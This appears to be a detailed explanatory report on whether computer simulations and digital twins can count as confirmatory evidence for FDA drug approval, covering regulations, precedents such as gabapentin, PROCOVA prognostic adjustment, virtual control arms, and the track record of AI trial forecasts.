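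The company could instead try to argue that the simulation is clinical. FDA regulations define a clinical investigation as an experiment that involves giving a drug to at least one human subject or using it in one, and the FDA relied on that definition in its 2019 draft guidance on substantial evidence. In the revised draft of June 2026, the FDA also counts observational studies, but these still involve real patients, whom researchers follow without choosing their treatment. In 2022, Congress added a definition of "nonclinical test" to section 505 that includes computer modelling alongside cell and animal tests. The main purpose was to let companies use alternatives to animal testing before they start trials in people, but it would still be hard to argue that a method is nonclinical in one part of section 505 and clinical in another.

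A separate regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, sets out what makes a study adequate and well-controlled. A simulated trial has several of the required features almost automatically. It has a control group, the computer assigns virtual patients to treatments without bias, and nobody can guess who is taking placebo. But the regulation also requires adequate assurance that the subjects have the disease, and reliable methods of assessing how they respond. A virtual patient has kidney disease only because a modeller specified it, and nobody can assess its response because the model calculates it.

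The regulation's purpose is a bigger obstacle. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, companies conduct clinical investigations to distinguish a drug's effect from other influences on patients' results. Modellers can always tell these apart in a simulation because they wrote each one into the equations. Randomisation and blinding prevent mistakes in interpreting real patients' results, which a simulation does not produce.

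The sentence that Congress added in 1997 is much less restrictive. It lets a company add confirmatory evidence from before or after its single trial, and this evidence doesn't have to be clinical, controlled or even an investigation. The FDA only has to determine, "based on relevant science", that the trial and the confirmatory evidence are sufficient together. This wording doesn't exclude simulations, so whether one counts depends on what the FDA considers convincing.

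### Seven kinds of confirmatory evidence

The FDA explains what it means by confirmatory evidence in most detail in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023), a draft that lists seven types. Simulation is not among them, although the FDA describes the list as incomplete. The table gives an example of each type for tarvolide and a way a model might help.

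| Type of evidence | Example for tarvolide | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence from a related indication | A successful trial in another kidney disease | A comparison of doses and effects in the two diseases |
| Mechanistic or pharmacodynamic evidence | Tests showing that the drug blocks its target in patients | A link between the effect on the target and the loss of kidney function |
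| A relevant animal model | Slower kidney failure in treated animals | The equivalent human dose |
| Other drugs of the same class | Trials of approved drugs with the same mechanism | A prediction of tarvolide's effect from theirs |
| Natural history | Records of how untreated patients decline | The decline to expect in the placebo group |
| Real-world data | Health records of people who take the drug for another disease | Adjustment for differences between patients |
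| Expanded access | Outcomes of very ill patients who got the drug outside a trial | Their likely outcomes without the drug |

In every row, the model is a way of interpreting observed data. This matches the FDA's general requirement that confirmatory evidence come from "quality data derived from an appropriate source".

A simulation of how tarvolide works would fit best under mechanistic evidence. Under the FDA's conditions for this type, scientists should understand the disease process well, and the drug should clearly act on its main driver. If a disease has several causes and the drug affects only one, mechanistic data may not be enough. Most of the FDA's examples are simpler. Patients with mucopolysaccharidosis type I, for instance, lack an enzyme, which laronidase replaces. A laboratory measurement can show that the enzyme is back, so nobody needs an elaborate simulation. Tarvolide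 would probably not meet the conditions, because chronic kidney disease has many causes, including diabetes and high blood pressure.

The FDA's criteria for animal evidence may be a better template for simulations. The agency is likely to consider only animal models that have already proved reliable for earlier drugs with the same intended effect in people, at similar levels of exposure. It gives the example of a drug meant to preserve kidney function, and the same requirement would make sense for a computer model of the kidney. The FDA also invites companies to propose non-animal methods that they consider validated, and it will consider whether such a method could be assessed as equivalent to an animal test. A simulation might therefore be able to replace the animal study, which is weaker evidence than a second trial.

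The most useful passage for modellers is a footnote on poorly understood diseases, where the FDA writes that a clear relationship between the amount of drug and its effect on a biomarker can be "particularly persuasive as confirmatory evidence". The idea is that if the biomarker responds more strongly to larger amounts of the drug, the benefit in the trial is more likely to come from the drug than from chance.

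The argument is weaker if modellers look for the same pattern in the trial's main outcome. Suppose the tarvolide trial divides its 1,000 patients equally among placebo, 50 mg and 100 mg. If the drug works as the earlier equation predicts, it preserves 2 units of kidney function at 50 mg and 3 units at 100 mg. But suppose the drug is useless and the 100 mg group does 3 units better than placebo by chance. The 100 mg group was probably a bit lucky and the placebo group a bit unlucky, so the 50 mg group will, on average, fall halfway between them and appear to do 1.5 units better than placebo. The standard error of that figure is about 1 unit, so the trial can't distinguish 1.5 from 2. An exposure–response model would fit a plausible curve to either result.

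A biomarker that varies less between patients can show the drug's effect more clearly. But the modellers should compare the doses that patients were randomly assigned, rather than the drug levels in their blood. If the kidneys help to clear tarvolide, patients with worse kidney function will have higher levels, and the modellers could mistake a consequence of the disease for an effect of the drug.

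### What the June 2026 draft changed

The US health department announced the revised draft guidance on 22 June as part of Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up clinical research, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). In the draft, the FDA focuses on the strength of evidence rather than the number of trials. It judges a trial by its design, conduct, analysis plan and results, and by how well these fit the rest of the drug's development. A company with a single trial will generally need either "strong" confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial.

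The FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other adequate and well-controlled trials, either of the same drug in a related disease, such as an earlier or later stage of the same cancer, or of similar drugs. By that standard, even a carefully built simulation of tarvolide would not be strong confirmatory evidence.

If the company has no such evidence, its trial must be highly persuasive. The FDA typically expects it to

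- enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, including enough Americans,
- measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm,
- produce a large enough benefit with little statistical uncertainty,
- show supportive results for other outcomes and across important groups of patients, and
- have few missing data, with conclusions that hold up under different assumptions.

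The early-phase results that justified running the trial may then be enough confirmatory evidence. The company could add a simulation but would hardly need it. So a simulation is too weak to be the strong evidence in one of the FDA's two main approaches and mostly unnecessary in the other.

The 2023 draft was more open to cases between these extremes. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a note for the law firm's clients, describes the earlier approach as a sliding scale, on which a less persuasive trial needed more confirmatory evidence. A company could hope to combine a fairly good trial with laboratory results, biomarkers and a model. In the new draft, the FDA generally expects either the trial or the confirmatory evidence to be convincing on its own.

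Mechanistic evidence also has a weaker standing than it did in 2023, when it was one of the seven ordinary types. The FDA now discusses it under "regulatory flexibility", which depends mainly on how severe and rare a disease is and whether patients have other treatments. The FDA's example is again a disease caused by a single defective gene or enzyme. Chronic kidney disease is serious, but it is common and doctors can already treat it, so tarvolide's maker would have a weak claim to this flexibility.

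The draft does not mention computer modelling, simulation or digital twins. The only models it mentions are animal models, in a footnote about the Animal Rule, and it has no equivalent of the 2023 footnote about exposure and biomarkers. It does not ban simulated evidence, however. The FDA accepts that other sources of confirmatory evidence "may be reasonable in certain settings", and that mechanistic evidence can come from "nonclinical studies". A company's lawyers could point out that Congress included computer modelling in its definition of nonclinical tests, but their argument would rest on a general phrase in a section written for exceptional cases.

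A simulation might be more useful before the trial. The FDA writes that the right significance level for a single trial depends on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. For a drug with poor prospects, the usual one-sided level of 0.025 may not be strict enough. The draft gives no formula for this, but the likelihood ratios used earlier can illustrate the effect. Suppose experts give tarvolide a 10% chance of working, and an independent simulator with a ratio of 4 predicts success. The chance rises to 31%. Without the simulator, the trial would need a significance level of 0.00625, a quarter of the usual one, to leave the FDA equally confident after a positive result. Keeping 90% power at that level would take about 1,360 patients instead of 1,000. If the FDA believed the ratio of 4, a good simulator might let the company enroll about 360 fewer patients, though the company would still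 need confirmatory evidence.

In its 2019 draft, the FDA had also described some large multicentre trials as legally and scientifically equivalent to two trials, which gave companies one way to do without confirmatory evidence. The FDA explains in its notice on the new draft that it removed this discussion because it may have caused confusion, and that a company relying on one trial must always provide confirmatory evidence. More companies will therefore need such evidence, even if a highly persuasive trial makes the requirement easy to meet.

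The revised text was still a draft in late August, when the FDA page was last available. The FDA plans to withdraw the 1998 guidance once the revision is final. The 2023 document is also a draft, and the agency has left open what it will do with it. Latham & Watkins advise companies to read both drafts before starting a single pivotal trial, because the 2023 one covers the sources of confirmatory evidence in more detail.

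Reviewers may also disagree about what "confirmatory evidence" means. The multiple sclerosis drug ocrelizumab had two trials in the relapsing form of the disease but only one in the primary progressive form. Citeline's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Confirmatory Evidence* reports that two senior FDA reviewers each explained their interpretation of the term in their memos on the drug. If the term needed explaining even when the evidence came from real trials, tarvolide's maker can't assume a reviewer will accept a simulation.

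### Gabapentin for pain after shingles

The closest precedent is gabapentin, which the FDA first approved for epilepsy in 1993. Its maker, Pfizer, later applied for approval to treat postherpetic neuralgia, a nerve pain that can last for months or years after a shingles rash heals. Pfizer had two randomised, placebo-controlled trials, in which a total of 563 patients rated their pain every day from 0 to 10. The first trial lasted eight weeks and compared 3,600 mg a day with placebo. The second lasted seven weeks and compared 1,800 mg and 2,400 mg a day with placebo.

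Both trials succeeded at every dose tested, but they had no dose in common, so the company had only one successful trial for each dose. The doses were also hard to compare, because the gut absorbs a smaller share of gabapentin as the dose goes up. Based on figures in the drug's label, the body absorbs only 2.3 times as much from 4,800 mg a day as from 1,200 mg.

*How Modeling and Simulation Have Enhanced Decision Making in New Drug Development* (Miller, Ewy and colleagues, 2005) describes how Pfizer used an exposure–response model to connect the trials. The model treated the change in a patient's pain as the sum of a placebo effect that varied over time and a drug effect that rose with the absorbed dose and then levelled off, like the curve for tarvolide. Patients had started at up to 900 mg a day and worked up to their target over three or four weeks, so each provided information about several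 doses. Time and dose increased together during those weeks, which could have made the two effects hard to separate, but the placebo groups showed how pain changed without the drug.

The modellers found that a single curve described the results of both trials, and that the results corroborated each other. The FDA approved the new use without asking for another trial. It also accepted a statement in the label that the modelling "provided confirmatory evidence of efficacy across all doses". Miller and colleagues, all Pfizer employees, say this was the first time a company had used exposure–response information in this way under the 1997 law.

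So the FDA has explicitly accepted a model as confirmatory evidence that a drug works. But this was an easy case. The company already had two successful trials of the same drug for the same pain, each with its own placebo group, so a chance result in one group could not affect both trials. Pain relief was also similar at all three doses, which made it unlikely that one of them would fail in a second trial. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the trials had confirmed each other and the model only removed a technical objection about doses. Tarvolide's maker, by contrast, would be using a model to make up for a missing trial.

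Carl Peck, a former director of the FDA's drug center, proposed with Donald Rubin and Lewis Sheiner in 2003 that one clinical trial plus "causal evidence of effectiveness" should be enough for approval. Miller and colleagues write that the 1997 law made it possible to approve a drug on a single pivotal trial supported by exposure–response information, though they expected such cases to be relatively rare. Gabapentin does not test the proposal because it had two trials.

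### Anti-seizure drugs used alone

Models have also helped anti-seizure drugs move from add-on treatment to use on their own. Companies usually test these drugs in patients who continue their existing medicines. A placebo-controlled trial of the drug alone would leave some patients with no treatment for their seizures, which can be dangerous. In 2016 the FDA advised companies they could extrapolate from add-on trials to sole treatment of partial-onset seizures. The following year it approved perampanel and brivaracetam for use alone. Some older seizure medicines make the body clear other drugs faster. A pharmacokinetic model can estimate how much more of the new drug patients may have in their blood after they stop taking those medicines.

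Modelling had a larger role for topiramate. In 2011 the FDA approved it for use alone as an initial treatment in children aged two to nine, without a trial testing it alone in that age group. The company showed that the relationship between exposure and seizures was similar in adults and young children who took topiramate with other drugs, and in adults and older children who took it alone. Modellers then used simulations to find doses that would give the younger children similar exposure.

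This inference takes more steps than the one for gabapentin, but randomised trials had already shown that topiramate prevents seizures, both alone and with other drugs. The FDA's June draft has a separate section on extending the "known effectiveness of an approved drug" to a new population or dose. A company may not need a new efficacy trial for that, but tarvolide has no known effectiveness to extend.

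### Real patients' data or virtual patients?

"Modelling" can mean reanalysing real patients' results, as Pfizer did, or generating virtual patients and submitting their outcomes as a trial. If the FDA distrusts Pfizer's model, its reviewers can fit another one to the same 563 patients, and Miller and colleagues report that the company gave them the models and the data. With virtual patients, a different model would have produced different outcomes, so the outcomes have no value as evidence unless the FDA trusts the model that generated them.

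Reanalysis also has limits. If tarvolide's modellers fit a new curve to data from the same 1,000 patients in the pivotal trial, they may find a pattern that is hard to explain by luck, but they will have no new patients in whom to check it. Gabapentin's modellers had the advantage of two independent trials to compare.

A simulation built on other data falls between the two. Suppose tarvolide's model uses biopsies from treated patients and the health records of people born with a gene variant that weakens the drug's target. Both are real observations, and the company could submit them as mechanistic and real-world evidence without simulating anything. The model could still help by estimating whether the change seen in the biopsies is large enough to preserve 3 units of kidney function over three years. That estimate would be an interpretation of the evidence, and reviewers could accept or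 reject it without discarding the biopsies. Presenting the same calculation as a trial of 1,000 virtual patients would add no information and make it harder for reviewers to see which observations the result depends on.

The company would also have to disclose unfavourable simulation results. In the 2023 draft, the FDA reminds companies that they must submit all relevant information from any source, so that they do not select only what favours the drug. If the modellers tried ten versions of the simulation and four predicted no benefit, the FDA would need to know about those four. The FDA also wants companies to discuss their plans for confirmatory evidence by the end of Phase 2, when nobody knows how the pivotal trial will turn out and the company can still commit to one version of the model.

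## How are digital twins used in trials that regulators accept?

Regulators accept digital twins in pivotal trials for prognostic covariate adjustment, which makes the estimate of a drug's effect more precise without replacing any patient's results. The best-known version is PROCOVA, from the company Unlearn.

### How the adjustment works

Tarvolide's maker would train a model on records of past kidney patients who took a placebo or ordinary treatment. Modellers check its predictions on patients they left out of the training, then lock the model so nobody can change it during the trial.

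When the pivotal trial enrols its patients, the model uses their starting measurements to predict how much filtering capacity each of them would lose on placebo over three years. This prediction is the patient's prognostic score. Everyone gets a score, including the people who will take tarvolide. The company randomises the patients as usual, and at the end of the trial statisticians fit the regression

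loss = *a* + *b* × drug + *c* × score

where "drug" is 1 for patients on tarvolide and 0 for patients on placebo. If *b* is −3, the drug preserves 3 units. The number *c* measures how closely the patients' actual losses followed their scores. The regression estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the trial's own patients.

Suppose the placebo group loses 12 units on average and the tarvolide group loses 9, a difference of 3. The scores show that the tarvolide group happened to include slightly healthier people, with an average predicted loss of 11.7 units, compared with 12.3 in the placebo group. If *c* is 1, this imbalance accounts for 0.6 of the 3 units, so the adjusted estimate of the benefit is 2.4.

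The adjustment also removes the predictable part of the variation between patients, which makes the margin of error smaller. The saving in patients depends on *r*, the correlation between the scores and the actual outcomes within each group:

patients needed = patients needed without adjustment × (1 − *r*²)

The fraction of patients saved is the square of the correlation, so the 1,000-patient trial needs 750 patients with a correlation of 0.5 and 910 with a correlation of 0.3. The 850 patients in the earlier example correspond to a correlation of about 0.39.

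### Why a bad model cannot invent a benefit

The real placebo patients correct for errors in the model. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that ordinary care has improved and the model predicts 2 units too much loss for everyone. Both groups' scores rise by 2, so the difference between them stays at 0.6 and the estimated benefit is still 2.4 units. If the scores are pure noise, they don't predict outcomes, so *c* in the regression is close to zero and the estimated benefit is roughly the unadjusted 3 units.

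*Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler and colleagues, 2020) showed that in a large enough trial, adjusting for a score never makes the estimate less precise, and usually makes it more precise even if the model is imperfect. For this guarantee to hold, modellers must build the score without using the trial's data, the company must specify it in advance, and it may use only measurements from before treatment. A blood test from month six, for example, could already reflect the drug's effect, so adjusting for it could hide part of that effect.

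A bad model can still make the trial miss a real benefit. Suppose tarvolide's maker expects a correlation of 0.5, enrols 750 patients and gets a correlation of 0.3. A useless drug still passes only 2.5% of the time, but the chance of detecting a real 3-unit benefit falls from 90% to 84%. If the scores are worthless, that chance falls to 80%.

In *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026) therefore rate the consequences of an error as low, arguing that the sponsor bears the risk of an underpowered trial. They work for Unlearn and Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies. Their argument is mostly fair, but patients also lose if an effective drug fails its trial. As a safeguard, they suggest that statisticians check partway through the trial how well the scores predict outcomes, without learning who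 took the drug. More people would be enrolled if the correlation were too low.

The guarantee is less simple for outcomes such as the time until a patient's kidneys fail. Statisticians usually analyse these with a Cox model, which estimates a hazard ratio, the relative rate at which the event happens in the two groups. Adding a covariate to such a model can change the quantity it estimates. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) illustrates the problem using odds ratios. In its invented example, a drug multiplies the odds of success by 8 both in patients with a certain biomarker and in patients without it, but by only 4.8 in all patients together. Hazard ratios can behave the same way. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) confirms that simply adding a prognostic score to a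 Cox model loses the no-risk property, and proposes a different test that keeps it.

This matters for a company that relies on a single trial, because the FDA's June draft favours outcomes such as death or irreversible harm. If tarvolide's maker switched its trial's outcome from filtering capacity to kidney failure to satisfy the FDA, it could no longer use the simplest form of the adjustment.

### What the EMA and the FDA agreed to

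The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts the method for the primary analysis of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes (measurements on a scale, such as filtering capacity). The agency's drug committee reasoned that PROCOVA is a special case of analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a regression that statisticians have long used to adjust for characteristics such as age. PROCOVA therefore has the same protection against false positives, even if the prognostic model is poor, so the committee could approve the statistical procedure without having to trust any particular AI model.

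The committee did not approve a way of building the model. It could not tell whether prediction would work in every disease, and it warned that complex machine-learning models can overfit and that data from past patients may predict poorly once treatments change. It also did not single out PROCOVA as the method to use. A company should show that the score does better than ordinary adjustment for a few characteristics. If adjusting for age and starting kidney function would already reduce the tarvolide trial from 1,000 patients to 900, a score that reduces it to 850 saves only 50 more.

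Companies planning a smaller trial also have to allow for the score performing worse than expected. Unlearn proposed multiplying the measured correlation by a safety factor, close to 1 after extensive validation on outside data and perhaps 0.5 if the modellers built and tested the model on the same data. With a measured correlation of 0.5, a factor of 0.9 leaves a saving of 20%, and a factor of 0.5 leaves 6%. The committee accepted this as a rule of thumb but also wanted companies to test other assumptions. It objected that Unlearn's demonstration on an old Alzheimer's trial excluded patients who dropped out, which the committee would not accept in a real application.

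In its 2023 guidance, the FDA likewise accepts linear adjustment when estimating a treatment's average effect, even if the regression misrepresents how patients' characteristics relate to the outcome. Companies may use earlier studies to form "prognostic indices". But the guidance covers only randomised trials and does not address machine-learning methods of adjustment.

Unlearn had also asked the FDA to admit PROCOVA to a pilot programme for new drug-development tools. The agency declined because its guidance already covered the method. *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024), a post on the company's blog, reproduces the reply. The FDA agreed with the EMA that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA, and added that the method "may or may not" give a more precise estimate than more traditional adjustment. The agency also recommended caution about making trials smaller,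 since a score that predicts well in past data may do worse in the new trial. Planning the trial as if there were no adjustment is often safer, though the adjustment then increases the trial's power instead of reducing its size.

### How many patients twins have saved

AbbVie's AWARE trial tested tilavonemab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, in 453 patients over 96 weeks. After the trial ended, *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) used Unlearn's twins to predict each patient's decline on placebo. The correlation with the actual change was 0.36 on a scale of memory and daily functioning and 0.305 on a cognitive test. By the formula, these correlations would reduce the number of patients needed by 13% and 9%. Wang and colleagues, who work for AbbVie and Unlearn, estimate the potential overall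 reduction at 5 to 10%.

Other accounts of the same trial are more favourable. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) gives 9 to 15%, but classifies the result as exploratory because the adjustment was not in the trial's original analysis plan. In an interview with NeurologyLive, Unlearn cited savings of up to 15% overall, or up to 26% of the control group.

The control-group figure is larger because it assumes that the company removes only placebo patients. If a score reduces the number of patients needed by 15%, tarvolide's maker could run the trial with 425 people in each group, or keep 500 on the drug and about 370 on placebo. The second option has 26% fewer placebo patients but only 13% fewer patients in total. Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025), who all work for Unlearn, report in *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups*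 that the control group could shrink by up to 24% in a simulated version of a trial of donanemab, another Alzheimer's drug. In a trial with two equal groups, that is 12% of all the patients.

The saving may be larger in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Unlearn's *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development* gives a figure of about 19% for a completed Phase 3 trial with 513 participants.

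All these figures come from retrospective reanalyses or simulations of trials, mostly by people with a stake in the method. The saving also may not require sophisticated AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of AI in dementia research, reports that an independent group saved about as much with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a patient's decline from the most similar past patients.

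New trials have started to use twins. Unlearn's *Real trials, real impact* mentions positive feedback from the FDA on a planned Phase 2b/3 study. But in May 2026, two statisticians from the European regulators' network told colleagues from industry that they saw few submissions with scores of this kind, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of pharmaceutical statisticians. They disliked that the scores are hard to interpret and that every company might bring its own. They also doubted whether companies should use covariates to make trials smaller at all, since trials still need enough patients to study safety, secondary outcomes and subgroups.

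The industry statisticians asked why anyone needs to interpret a score whose only purpose is to improve precision. This answers the first complaint well, because the result stays valid even if nobody understands the score. The concern about size is harder to answer. With 425 people on tarvolide instead of 500, the chance of seeing the rare liver failure from the earlier example falls from 39% to 35%. Removing only placebo patients avoids this loss. But the EMA notes that a score trained on untreated patients may predict better in the placebo group than in the drug group. When the groups are unequal in size, this can produce too many false positives unless statisticians use a more robust calculation of the margin of error.

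### Twins in place of placebo patients

A virtual control arm replaces placebo patients' results with the same predictions, so the model's average error directly biases the estimated treatment effect.

In the earlier example, a prediction error of 2 units made a useless drug seem to preserve 2 units of kidney function. With 500 patients on the drug and scores that correlate 0.5 with the outcome, the standard error is about 0.57 units, so the drug passes 94% of the time. With 1,000 patients, this rises to 99.9%. In a randomised trial that adjusts for the same flawed predictions, the drug would pass 2.5% of the time.

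Keeping some real controls reduces the error. If the company gives 250 people placebo, adds 250 virtual controls and counts both equally, the false benefit falls from 2 units to 1. Statisticians can also compare the 250 placebo patients with their own twins. If the twins are off by 2 units, the difference would be statistically significant about 70% of the time. Statisticians could then use the difference to correct the virtual patients, but this is close to what prognostic covariate adjustment already does, and the correction's precision still depends on the number of real placebo patients.

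The model can be accurate on past data and still be wrong for a new trial. Yang gives the example of training data that cover patients only while they stay on their assigned treatment. If the new trial counts everyone, including people who stop taking their tablets, a model trained on such data predicts something different from what the trial measures.

One test of virtual controls used I-CONECT, a 186-person trial that compared frequent video chats with short weekly phone calls for socially isolated people aged 75 and over. Wu's synthetic patients responded similarly to the real control group, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Your digital twin might save your life* (2025). A trial this small can't rule out an error in the virtual controls as large as a modest drug's effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues call the feasibility of these techniques "largely untested" in *Digital twins techniques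 in the design of Alzheimer's disease clinical trials* (2025).

### The graft-versus-host control arm

The term "digital twin" sometimes covers much simpler methods. In *Construction of a digital twin of chronic graft vs. host disease patients*, Li, Chen and Peachey (2024) built a virtual control arm for trials of new first treatments for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a transplant donor attack the patient's body. The usual first treatment is a steroid such as prednisone. Li and Peachey work for Phesi, a company that maintains a large database of clinical trial results.

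Their software searched the database for suitable patients and found 2,042 in 32 cohorts (groups of patients in published studies). Only eight of these cohorts, with 438 patients, had received prednisone and reported six-month responses in a comparable way. Their response rates ranged from 48% to 66%. Weighted by cohort size, the average was 52.7%, which they present as the rate a new drug has to beat.

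This is an average of published results, not predictions for individual patients, so it is not a digital twin in the sense used here. Some of the patients had also received an experimental treatment along with prednisone, which may have raised the average. The authors concluded that the 52.7% agreed with a range of 40 to 60% from the medical literature. But almost any plausible result would fall within a range that wide, and the paper they cite for it is about acute graft-versus-host disease, a different condition. They did not compare their virtual arm with the control group of a randomised trial excluded from the average.

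Suppose a company adds a useless drug to prednisone in a trial of 200 patients, 60% of whom would respond to prednisone alone. The response rate would be significantly higher than the 52.7% benchmark in 54% of such trials. A real control group would also have a response rate of about 60%, so the apparent benefit would disappear.

### The rules for external controls

A virtual control arm has to meet at least the standards that regulators apply to other controls from outside a trial. US regulations allow historical controls but usually reserve them for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality or drugs whose effect is self-evident. Neither applies to chronic kidney disease, because patients decline slowly and at very different rates.

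ICH E10, an international guideline that the FDA has adopted, describes a good external control. AgencyIQ's *Regulators, stakeholders weigh in on external controls for oncology trials* quotes the main passage. The company should have detailed information about the control patients, including individual patient data where relevant. These patients should resemble the trial participants as closely as possible and have received similar care in a similar setting. Doctors should have measured their outcomes at similar times and by similar methods.

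The graft-versus-host arm does well on measurement because it includes only cohorts with comparable definitions and a six-month result. It does badly on individual data because it has only group averages. Twins of the tarvolide patients would match those patients' recorded characteristics exactly, which is an advantage over an ordinary historical group. But the model would still have learned from the outcomes of other people, in other years and perhaps under different care, and exact matching on age and blood tests does not correct for those differences.

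In October 2024, the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence was open to considering digital twins in place of placebo patients but not ready to endorse them, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA ‘Thinking Deeply’ On ‘Digital Twins’ As Placebo Control*. One official said the agency was "still thinking very deeply" about the subject as a matter of policy. Yang's November 2026 survey of the rules lists newer FDA and EMA documents on AI, but none that endorses a particular use of twins.

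Companies use virtual controls mainly in early trials. In February, Unlearn (2026) announced that its twins would serve as outside comparators in a Phase 1/2 trial of a gene-based ALS treatment from VectorY Therapeutics, for exploratory analysis only. A large drug company is using them in a similar way in a Phase 1b study of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, according to Unlearn's *Driving clinical trial innovation with our partners*. Such comparisons can help a company decide whether to continue with a drug. In July, Unlearn told the FDA in *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) that a twin used as a benchmark "does not stand in for a randomized control".

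### How far is this from a trial without patients?

Yang ranks the uses of digital twins by how much of the trial's data a model generates, from prognostic adjustment at the bottom to a fully simulated trial at the top. Yang considers fully simulated trials most useful today for early exploration and designing real trials.

By the formula, reducing the tarvolide trial from 1,000 patients to 100 would require a correlation of about 0.95, but the twins in AWARE reached 0.36 at best. Even perfect predictions for placebo patients would not show the drug's effect, which a simulated second trial would need. Regulators accepted prognostic adjustment because data from real, randomised patients provide the estimate of the effect and correct the model's mistakes, so their acceptance is not a precedent for a trial without such patients.

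Twins could still make a real second trial smaller. The 500 placebo patients in tarvolide's first trial would be excellent training data, since they had the same disease, clinic visits and creatinine test as the second trial's patients would. If the resulting scores reached a correlation of 0.39, the second trial would need 850 patients instead of 1,000. Reusing the first trial's data is not circular, because a lucky or unlucky placebo group would only make the scores less accurate. But the company would have to wait for the first trial to finish instead of running the two side by side.

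## How well have simulated trials predicted real results?

Modellers can adjust a simulation until it matches a result they already know, so the fairest test is a forecast given to someone outside the company before the trial's results are known. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave the news agency Reuters its forecasts for several prominent drug trials. By 7 October six of the trials had results, and five of the six forecasts were right, according to Beasley's *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success* (2026).

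### BioinvestGPT's forecasts

The company says it uses DNA sequencing to simulate people who fit a trial's entry criteria, and then tests a model of the drug on them.

| Product | Developer | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy | Novartis | No significant benefit | Failed |
| Melanoma vaccine | Moderna and Merck | Success | Succeeded |
| Wainua, a heart drug | AstraZeneca and Ionis | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
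| Ziltivekimab, a heart drug | Novo Nordisk | Failure of its first trial | Failed |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Vaxcyte | Success | Succeeded |
| Pelacarsen, a heart drug | Novartis | Success | Failed |

BioinvestGPT correctly predicted that the del-desiran trial would fail, when Novartis and its investors seem to have expected success. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. Someone who predicted failure every time would have got three or four of the six right, depending on how Wainua is counted, so BioinvestGPT did better than a fixed guess.

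But six trials is a very small sample. If they were a random sample of the company's forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from 36% to 99.6%. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five of the six right 11% of the time. The six probably weren't a random sample, since the company decided which forecasts to share.

The wrong prediction among the six was for pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. In a trial with 8,323 patients, the drug lowered lipoprotein(a) but did not reduce cardiovascular events, according to The Biotech Times' *Novartis pelacarsen Phase III trial fails to cut CV events* (2026). Fidler (2026), in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class*, calls the result a surprise with important implications for heart research. BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi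 Lovetrue told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle. That may be correct, but he found the explanation after seeing the result, so the revised model needs a new test. Trials of other drugs that target the same particle could provide one.

Pelacarsen changed a measurement in the expected direction, and the model wrongly predicted that patients would benefit. If the drug had passed a first trial by luck, the simulation would have confirmed that misleading result. Tarvolide's modellers could easily make the same kind of mistake.

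### The lupus trials and Biogen's objection

In October BioinvestGPT also predicted that litifilimab, a Biogen antibody, would fail in two Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus. It made the same prediction for two Phase 2 trials of Takeda's zasocitinib, one in Crohn's disease and one in ulcerative colitis. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, said he had "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism and did not think AI was close to making definitive predictions.

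Diana Gallagher, who heads clinical development for immunology and two other fields at Biogen, objected that an algorithm that relies on historical data could be prone to predicting failure for any lupus drug, because only two biologic drugs have ever won approval for the disease.

Biogen announced on 3 December that both lupus trials, TOPAZ-1 and TOPAZ-2, had missed their main goal. No results from the zasocitinib trials had appeared by then.

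The failure doesn't refute Gallagher's objection. If one lupus drug in ten works, a model that always predicts failure is right 90% of the time but wrong about every drug that works. To answer her, a model would also have to predict the successes, and Biogen had one. In a third trial, AMETHYST, the same antibody, litifilimab, clearly helped patients with cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin (p = 0.0001). Predicting both that success and the failure in systemic lupus would have shown real knowledge of the drug. BioinvestGPT told Reuters that litifilimab was "suboptimal" for the systemic lupus patients, but Beasley reports no forecast for AMETHYST.

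The objection may also apply less to BioinvestGPT than to its competitors. Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku* (2026) describes BioinvestGPT's model as based on the human genome rather than on traditional data.

The two TOPAZ trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so it makes sense to count them as one forecast. Six of the seven forecasts were then correct, with an interval from 42% to 99.6%. For a simulation that has to confirm a positive trial, how often it predicts success for drugs that fail matters more than its overall accuracy. BioinvestGPT predicted success for one of the four products that failed, or 25%, with an interval from 0.6% to 81%.

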